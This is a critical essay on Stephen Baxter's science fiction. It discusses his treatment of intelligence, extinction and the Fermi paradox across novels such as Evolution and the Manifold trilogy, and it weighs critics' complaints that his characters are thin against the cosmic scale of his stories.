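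The reason is largely that a human brain uses so much energy, about a fifth of what the body burns at rest. This is worthwhile while people live in large groups, where they have to co-operate with their neighbours and outguess them. A few scattered survivors digging for roots might benefit more from using the same energy for stronger jaws or more children. Baxter thinks about evolution in these terms. When Palmer asked about his research for the novel, he said he had gone to a conference on human evolution and had evolutionary biologists check the manuscript. He admitted a bias towards "physical" interpretations, such as how much energy a hominid needed to find, over "vague speculations about her 'intention'". The bias suits "Descendants" better than Mother's episode, which is mostly about intention, although Baxter does give her gift a physical basis in her brain.

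Clute summarises the human part of the story as a "brief ascendancy" followed by devolution, in which later generations lose abilities such as language and reasoning. He compares it to *The Time Machine* and thinks Baxter argues the case more closely. Wells's Eloi grew feeble-minded because life was too comfortable to require thought. Baxter's post-humans lose their intelligence even though their lives are hard, which is a bleaker idea because it means danger won't necessarily keep us intelligent.

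"Devolution" does suggest a fall down a ladder, but evolution has no ladder. A cave fish that loses its eyes has not failed at anything. If intelligence lasts only while it is useful, it is no more fragile than eyesight. Baxter's point is that it gets no special protection, which many readers will still find upsetting. Carey, in *Evolution*, applies a line from the musical *1776*, "That man could depress a hyena", to this novel and many of Baxter's others.

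Reviewers even differ over when the human story ends. Seddon (2008), in *Evolution, by Stephen Baxter (2002)*, describes it as running to "final extinction" in five hundred million years. Philobiblon's *The human race* still calls the creatures that depend on the tree "we". Both include humanity's biological descendants whether or not they are intelligent. If the story lasted only as long as intelligence did, it would end much earlier, unless intelligence survived in some other form. Whyte suggests that it may have. He thinks the real heirs of humanity in the novel are robotic explorers of other planets, and he would have liked to read more about them. If those machines can think, intelligence has outlived the animals that built them, even in the book where it seems most easily lost.

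### Three answers to one question

The Manifold novels use the Fermi paradox to ask whether intelligence is rare. The galaxy is old enough for a single ambitious species to have spread across it many times over, and each book gives a different explanation for the absence of visitors. Each also has a version of the same hero, the space entrepreneur Reid Malenfant. At Boundary's Edge's *Book Review Time Space by Stephen Baxter* (2025) notes that we are alone in *Time* but only the latest of many civilisations in *Space*. In a piece also titled *Space*, Olson finds the two books inconsistent and can't tell what Baxter is trying to do. The inconsistency is deliberate, since Baxter wanted to try out rival answers.

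The idea for *Space* came from a plot problem. In a 2001 essay on his official website, under *The Works of Stephen Baxter*, Baxter explains that he had been writing stories about aliens who crossed the galaxy through teleport gates no faster than light. After a couple of years he began to wonder why nobody had invented anything better. One possible answer was that something "regularly slams us all back down to pond life". In this universe intelligence is common and keeps arising, but disaster always strikes before it gets far. In *Evolution*, by contrast, intelligence can be lost without a disaster, because humanity's descendants do better without large brains.

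The third book, *Origin*, turns from aliens to hominids. At least five kinds, some cleverer than we are, live on a red moon that replaces our own. Publishers Weekly's *Manifold* also mentions a super-race that has been manipulating human evolution. Clute reads the whole sequence in this light, saying that Baxter gives no final answer that humans could understand, though some higher entity, for whom we are all "iterations in an experiment", may have one. If he is right, even our solitude in *Time* may be a condition of the experiment, and it would tell us little about how rare minds are in general.

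*Time* comes closest to treating mind as precious because it is scarce. *Time (Manifold 1)*, Ansible's review on Langford's website, describes how a visionary named Taine uses what philosophers call the doomsday argument to convince Malenfant that humanity is likely to die out in about two hundred years. Suppose 100 billion people have been born so far. If there will only ever be 200 billion, you and I come about halfway down the list, which is unremarkable. If there will be 100 trillion, we are in the first tenth of one per cent, which looks like a strange coincidence. On this argument, the shorter list is therefore more likely. Langford objects that any future with humans in it requires somebody to be alive now. He asked Baxter about the argument and was relieved to learn that Baxter doesn't take it seriously.

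The plot doesn't straightforwardly treat intelligence as fragile either. Malenfant travels through a series of wormholes into ever later futures, where our descendants harness stars, then whole galaxies, then black holes after everything else has gone dark. They keep thinking until no energy is left, and it is hard to imagine a less fragile form of intelligence. But they are dissatisfied with what they have, and Langford is surprised that Baxter judges total human mastery of the cosmos "not good enough". The descendants therefore reach back to our century and act through the Blues, a group of super-gifted children whom ordinary people fear and persecute. The Blues set off a cataclysm that will remake the universe and give other minds a chance.

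In *Time*, humanity's heirs therefore choose to end it, after a demonstration that mind could have lasted almost forever. A second intelligent species begins with a genetically enhanced squid, who turns out to be pregnant after Malenfant's company sends her to pilot its first asteroid mission. Within two hundred years her descendants have settled the asteroid belt and mined Jupiter for fuel. When the end comes, they are fleeing the solar system at close to the speed of light. Minds are rare in this universe because they seldom evolve, but they thrive once someone creates them.

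### When mind fills the universe

Clute considers Baxter's standard ending to be a transcendence in which posthumans may hope to join an intelligence as large as the universe "as motes might aspire to join the sun". At least one substantial book, *Evolution*, doesn't end this way. But Clute is right that Baxter is strongly drawn to the idea, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that intelligence can't last.

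Intelligence doesn't always last after transcending, either. The timeline of the Xeelee Sequence on Baxter's website places the events of *Transcendent* around the year 500,000 and labels them "the high-water mark of human destiny". The next era is headed "The Fall of Mankind". Humanity starts to retreat almost at once, though a reader who stopped at *Transcendent* would think intelligence had prevailed.

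*Transcendent* also addresses what Baxter's godlike descendants would want, a question his fiction usually leaves aside. In a 2005 essay on the same website, he traces the book to a letter by Stapledon that Clarke had sent him, in which Stapledon wrote that the final utopia "must somehow redeem the past". Baxter liked this as a motive for beings who already had everything else, but he was much less sure that they could do it. Wiping out past suffering seemed to him morally empty, and making happy copies of the people who suffered would leave the originals as they were. So the mass mind in the novel, which he describes as highly evolved but flawed, meddles with our century in search of a redemption that may be impossible. Like Mother, it can see more than anyone before it and is unhappy as a result. Harrison doesn't use *Transcendent* as an example, but it supports his argument better than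 the Xeelee novels he does use.

### What Baxter believes

Outside his fiction, Baxter has made several remarks about intelligence that seem to conflict unless one separates the premise of a novel from his own opinion. The most sweeping is in ActuSF's undated *Interview de Stephen Baxter V.O*, given while he was working on Time's Tapestry. Asked whether humans think too highly of themselves, he said no, and that this is what *Time* is about. He added that if we are the only intelligence that ever evolves, we may be "the consciousness, and conscience, of the whole universe", so we ought not to blow ourselves up, because the universe might then remain without mind forever.

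The argument from *Time* depends on our being the only minds in the universe. Speaking for himself to Palmer in 2005, Baxter said his gut feeling was that it is absurd to imagine a universe empty of mind except for us. He was fairly sure that there is no civilisation like ours on this side of the galaxy's core, so he expected the others to be very strange, perhaps with utterly different goals. If he is right, our extinction would not leave the universe mindless, so the argument loses most of its force. Part of it might still hold, because minds with nothing like our goals could be conscious but have no conscience, and we might then be the only creatures who care about cruelty. Baxter doesn't make that argument, but his two remarks are compatible with it.

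He also thinks our successors will probably drive us to extinction. When ActuSF asked whether the future of humanity lies in inhumanity, he said "Perhaps. Probably." He said the genetic differences between us and earlier hominids were tiny but made us aliens to the Neanderthals. We had no empathy for them and out-competed them into extinction, and he saw no reason why "Homo Superior" wouldn't do the same to us. In a 2008 talk to the H. G. Wells Society, he found a similar idea in Wells's story "The Grisly Folk", where humans and Neanderthals fight to extermination because they want the same caves and flint. In that talk, though, he was describing what Wells seemed to believe.

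This outcome follows from the same principle as the seemingly opposite one in *Evolution*, where cleverer creatures give way to duller ones. The cleverer of two species wins when they compete for the same living and intelligence decides the contest, but a species loses its intelligence once it stops being useful. Baxter can therefore consistently hold that a brighter species might replace us soon and that its distant descendants might lose that intelligence and live in trees.

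His high regard for the human mind is harder to reconcile with his account of its history. He says that the species that may be the universe's conscience began by wiping out its nearest relatives without remorse, and that a more intelligent species would treat us no better. So intelligence, as he describes it, doesn't imply conscience. He is still hopeful, and told ActuSF that we "may just be sane enough to save ourselves". We have survived the Ice Ages, the Black Death and what he calls "an insane predilection for war", even with nuclear weapons.

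## Are his characters thin, and does the scale make them so?

Baxter's hope that humanity will save itself is easier to share if you care about his characters, and critics have often found it difficult to care about them. The usual defence is that anyone would look small beside a galaxy, but it works much better against some of the critics' complaints than others.

Clute, in the SF Encyclopedia, says *Raft* suffers from an "ineptly conceived protagonist". In *Anti-Ice* he hears an occasional "almost metallic flatness" of tone, and a lack of feeling whenever individual people come to the foreground. He thinks this also mutes *The Time Ships*, which he considers Baxter's finest early novel. In 1999 the York reviewer of *Vacuum Diagrams*, on *Books*, called the stories "short on characterisation, but long on hard science". The reviewer doubted that people 3,500 years from now would have names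 like Eve and Jack, or discuss twentieth-century physics in twentieth-century terms, but still found the book fun and worth reading. Elizabeth O'Reilly, in the British Council profile, thinks characterisation is the weakness of the Manifold trilogy.

*The Siege of Earth*, a 2007 post by an admirer on the blog of the journal *Vector*, makes the most precise complaint, which is about one sentence in Baxter's story "Last Contact". Maureen, a widow, tells her visiting daughter Caitlin that she will pass her cottage on to another lonely person when she is done with it. Caitlin was "silent at that, silent at the mention of the future". The blogger finds the last phrase clumsy, arguing that Baxter could have let readers feel uneasy for a while and then guess for themselves that the world was about to end.

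That sentence is about two women on a lawn, so its faults are hard to blame on cosmic scale. *Anti-Ice* doesn't involve deep time either, and Rees's story in *Raft* fits inside one lifetime. At least some of the problem must be ordinary weakness in craft.

### Poole as witness

Wolfe makes the best case for blaming the scale in his Vector essay, "The Settee and the Stars". Stapledon could describe billions of years in a sort of visionary history with hardly any individuals. Wolfe doubts anybody could publish such a book now, because writers such as Heinlein and Asimov moved science fiction towards stories about people, set inside a larger history. Baxter wants Stapledon's effect but has to get it with characters and plots.

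Wolfe's evidence is the timeline of the Xeelee Sequence, which runs from twenty billion years ago to ten million years in the future and names only one person, in the entry "A.D. 3621: Birth of Michael Poole". Wolfe calls Poole "as much a witness as an actor", rather than the messiah one might expect. Baxter needs someone present when the universe ends, because otherwise he could describe it only in the abstract.

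The timeline itself is weak evidence that the characters are thin. A chronology of the Earth would leave out Napoleon, and he could still be vivid in a novel. But Wolfe is right that making a character a witness can leave him thin. A witness has to survive and keep looking, and a writer can arrange both without giving him much of a personality.

Wolfe then looks at three stories from 2007 and 2008 in which Baxter sets a family beside something enormous. In "Turing's Apples", a radio telescope on the far side of the Moon picks up signals from a civilisation six thousand light years away. Wilson, who works on the project, persuades his brother Jack to decode them with software Jack designed for spying on citizens. The signals contain an artificial intelligence, which starts to rebuild the Moon as a record of our universe for the far future. Jack also describes their childhood in Milton Keynes,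 their father's funeral and a cousin's deaf daughter. Wilson won't learn sign language for the girl, and Jack remarks on the irony that a man trying to talk to aliens can't speak to a child in his own family.

Wolfe thinks the family plot gives the story a human dimension but that the two plots mostly stay separate. That seems slightly harsh, going by Wolfe's own summary, because the obsessiveness that made Wilson a bad uncle also helps decide what happens to the Moon. When the government decides to interrupt the download, he straps explosives to himself and occupies the project's offices, and the download has finished by the time he blows himself up.

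"Last Contact" has two characters and one setting, Maureen's garden. Caitlin is an astrophysicist who helped discover the Big Rip, a runaway increase in dark energy that is tearing the universe apart, starting with clusters of galaxies and working down to atoms. She visits in March, at midsummer and on 14 October, the day the Earth will be destroyed. They talk about couch grass, Caitlin's children, and the alien messages that have begun to arrive after half a century of silence. On the last visit, Maureen says she thinks the aliens "were just saying goodbye." Caitlin's husband and children have by then taken the poison pills that the National Health Service handed out.

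Wolfe concedes that this ending may be sentimental, but he considers the story the most unified of the three because it never becomes only a domestic tale or only a catastrophe. Baxter described it similarly to Harrison, as a story about the end of the universe whose "human core" is a mother and daughter. He also said that one of the ideas behind it was "speeded-up cosmology", which may explain why it works so well. The universe ends within a single growing season, between March and October, so the gardeners can watch it happen, whereas most of Baxter's cosmic events take millions of years.

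In "No More Stories", Simon visits his dying mother, who has always turned her children's crises into dramas about herself. Then the upstairs of the house goes dark, the local park disappears, and a priest explains that there are no people left. Simon's mother was one node of a global mind that wanted to live a human life, and she no longer needs the world that was staged around her. Wolfe objects that the twist reduces a carefully drawn family to a charade. Some of the family story survives, because Simon had always feared that his mother didn't love him, and she chose him to be with her at the end. But a reader can't tell whether she chose him because he was her son or because he was part of the staged life.

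The cosmic idea damages the characters only in "No More Stories", and Baxter could have chosen a different twist there. Wolfe thinks Baxter succeeds "only fitfully" but treats all three as experiments worth trying.

### The sublime

Roberts, in the same issue of Vector, thinks Baxter's fiction is about the gap between a single person and the whole of things. He finds this gap in the plots, where soldiers become cells of an army and families become hives, and in Baxter's habit of joining his stories together. *Resplendent* is a fix-up, a book assembled from separate stories, and each story explains the Silver Ghosts and the war again. Roberts compares reading them in order to driving across a cattle grid.

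He defends this with the philosopher Leibniz's idea that reality consists of countless simple units, or monads, each of which mirrors the entire universe from its own position. A Baxter story likewise stands alone and reflects the whole series. But no reader ever gets the whole, and Roberts thinks this is how Baxter achieves the sublime, the awe at something too vast to take in, which science fiction readers usually call the sense of wonder. In Kant's account, reason requires us to grasp an infinite series all at once, the imagination can't do it, and the strain produces the feeling. So for Roberts, the incompleteness of the whole is "not a failure, but a necessary precondition" of the effect.

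This is a good defence of Baxter's sprawl, but it doesn't excuse a flat character, because it requires only the universe to be incomplete, not the person looking at it. Roberts doesn't claim otherwise, and warns that if a writer focuses only on the vastness, readers' empathy "has nowhere to locate itself".

The blogger who disliked the sentence in "Last Contact" found that a livelier character helped "The Siege of Earth", the last story in *Resplendent*. It is set in the year 1,000,000 on a nearly deserted Mars, and its hero, Symat, is a fourteen-year-old runaway. The narrator mentions ruined worlds and immense engineering projects in passing, in an impersonal tone, and the blogger thinks the story works because Symat's reactions are so excitable by contrast. If that contrast is what makes the story moving, a duller boy would have made the universe less impressive too. Baxter also explains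 why a boy from the far future should resemble us. An immortal woman has spent several thousand years breeding a throwback, because an ancient machine that could save the Earth will obey only somebody it recognises as human, and the choice she bred Symat to make kills him.

*Evolution* is a harder case, because most of its early characters couldn't have complicated inner lives. Harrison argues in Vector that the narrator's voice holds the novel together. The narrator sounds modern, rather like a wildlife documentary's, compares dinosaurs to "parked tanks" and repeatedly steps back to show each creature's place in the long line of descent. Purga doesn't name herself or her mate, so the narrator names them. Plesi, two million years later, can at least think of her daughters as Strong and Weak. Giving Purga a subtle personality would be a mistake, and the narrator makes the connections that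 she can't. This justifies the thin characterization of a rodent-like primate, but it is a weaker defence of thin characters who can talk.

### Regina and after

Wolfe dates a change to *Coalescent* (2003). One of its two stories follows George Poole, who has just lost his father and learns that he has a twin sister whom the family gave to a secretive Catholic order in Rome. The other follows his distant ancestor Regina, a rich girl in Roman Britain. Her father castrates himself and dies, her mother disappears, and her soldier grandfather takes her to live on Hadrian's Wall. She keeps three crude figurines from her family's villa throughout. She is allied for a time with a warlord called Artorius, finds her mother in Rome and founds the order that later takes in George's sister.

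Wolfe considers Regina among the most complex characters Baxter had written by then, and thinks the book may be a "tipping point" because its human dramas are no longer just a way to view the history. Clute similarly praises the growing concern with families in Destiny's Children. A family lasts longer than a person but is still small enough to care about, so it lets Baxter connect one life to deep time. In *Coalescent* the result is horrible, because the order develops into a human hive. Regina's devotion to her family, the trait that makes her vivid, starts a society with little use for individuals. Wolfe still finds the balance between the domestic and the cosmic in these novels "somewhat forced and schematic".

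Keen's essay on Time's Tapestry is useful because the series is close to a controlled test of whether scale makes Baxter's characters thin. Each of the first three novels covers four or five hundred years in separate episodes, and Keen says the gaps leave Baxter less room to develop characters. Yet he finds the characterisation improving from book to book, although the structure hardly changes, so practice must explain some of the improvement. The fourth novel, *Weaver*, stays within the Second World War, and Keen thinks it the best of the series. The larger scale of the earlier books probably did weaken their characters, though Keen also suggests that Baxter knew the wartime period better.

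One detail in *Weaver* is almost the opposite of the sentence in "Last Contact". A woman says her daughter will be evacuated to Canada on the liner *City of Benares*. Readers who know that a torpedo sank the ship and killed many of the children on board will foresee the danger that the woman can't. Keen calls this detail heartbreaking.

Sleight says that Baxter, unlike Clarke, has "very visibly improved" at characterisation, but gives no examples. O'Reilly also sees improvement, and finds more psychological depth in *Flood* and *Ark* than in the earlier books. Sleight writes mainly about Baxter's humour, which is relevant to Clute's complaint about affectlessness. In "The Pevatron Rats", a mystery at a research laboratory escalates within twenty pages to giant rats with guns and armour. "The Twelfth Album" (1998) imagines one more Beatles record after *Abbey Road*, on which McCartney gives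 his best song, "Maybe I'm Amazed", to Lennon to sing. Sleight reads this as wishing away the bitterness of the band's last years. Baxter could evidently write with warmth about a subject this small five years before *Coalescent*.

Reviewers of the recent novels complain less about the characters than about the explanations that interrupt them. Letson (2022) found "as much explanation as event" in *Galaxias*, including three pages on a trip from the Earth to the Moon. But he was glad to follow three old university friends through the crisis, and called them a "human anchor point". Letson (2024) complained about "chalk talks" in *Creation Node*, such as a page and a half on the layout of the solar system that Baxter presents as a character's knowledge. Even so, the fates of four characters, one of them a birdlike alien, affected him more than the cosmology did. Pierce was less enthusiastic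 about the cast of *Fortress Sol*, whom she found "engaging enough" but perhaps not enough for readers bored by the engineering. She also thought the novel became overly didactic when its two young heroes toured the solar system.

The split that Wolfe noticed in "Turing's Apples" also persists in *The Thousand Earths*, which alternates between Mela, whose world is crumbling at its edges by sixty metres a day, and John Hackett, who returns from a voyage to find that five million years have passed. Letson says the two stories have different emotional effects and may not fit together as neatly as one might want. But Yon, at SFFWorld, praises Baxter's "muted writing style" in *Hearthspace* because it lets readers look at terrible acts and still follow the slavers' reasoning. This style sounds much like the flatness that Clute disliked in *Anti-Ice*, though Baxter uses it to better effect here.

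### Baxter's replies

In 2005 Palmer asked Baxter how he answers critics who think hard science fiction lacks good characterisation. He replied that the universe is an active character in such stories, like the gods in Greek myths, and that this "crowds out humanity a bit". He added that "the stories that work always have sympathetic characters at heart".

The comparison with the Greeks doesn't help him much. The gods interfere constantly in the *Iliad*, yet nobody thinks Achilles lacks personality. A large universe takes up room in a novel only when the author stops to explain it, which is what Letson objects to, and an author can choose to explain less. Baxter's second sentence also concedes a good deal, since it means that a story without sympathetic people doesn't work, whatever else is in it.

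Baxter gave Palmer a more interesting answer when he said he writes about "Dick characters, with doggedness and endurance, in Clarke universes". He meant Philip K. Dick, the American novelist whose ordinary people struggle on while reality breaks down around them. His example was Malenfant, the hero of Manifold, who is a Dick character but believes he is one of Heinlein's Competent Men. A man who is wrong about what sort of story he is in could make a good character, and Palmer mentions that Malenfant has a strong following. But O'Reilly thinks characterisation is the weak point of the Manifold trilogy. The characters' doggedness may be part of the problem, because Baxter also needs it in a character who is there to witness events.

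In 2010, when Harrison asked in *Vector* whether a deeper interest in character had led him to write about how tribes organise themselves, Baxter said he had "developed a deeper interest in the human reaction", which comes close to admitting that the interest used to be shallower. He also said that *Ark*, with its decades "in a tin can", and *Stone Spring*, whose people built no pyramids, forced him to rely on the characters for long stretches, with few special effects. This fits his remark about crowding, since having less spectacle to describe left him more room for people.

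He meant "the human reaction" to include societies as well as individuals. Haley, reviewing *Proxima* for GamesRadar+, says Baxter has "always been invested in the human side of things", but Haley's examples are geopolitics under climate change, the ethics of artificial intelligence and the flexible morals people need to survive. A novelist can handle these human concerns well without creating a character as memorable as Regina.

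None of these replies deals with the complaints about his prose. He told Palmer, though, that he had studied the short stories of Asimov, Larry Niven and Robert Sheckley, whose prose he called "deceptively straightforward", so at least some of the plainness is deliberate. The sentence about Caitlin isn't plain enough, and would be better if it ended at "Caitlin was silent at that".
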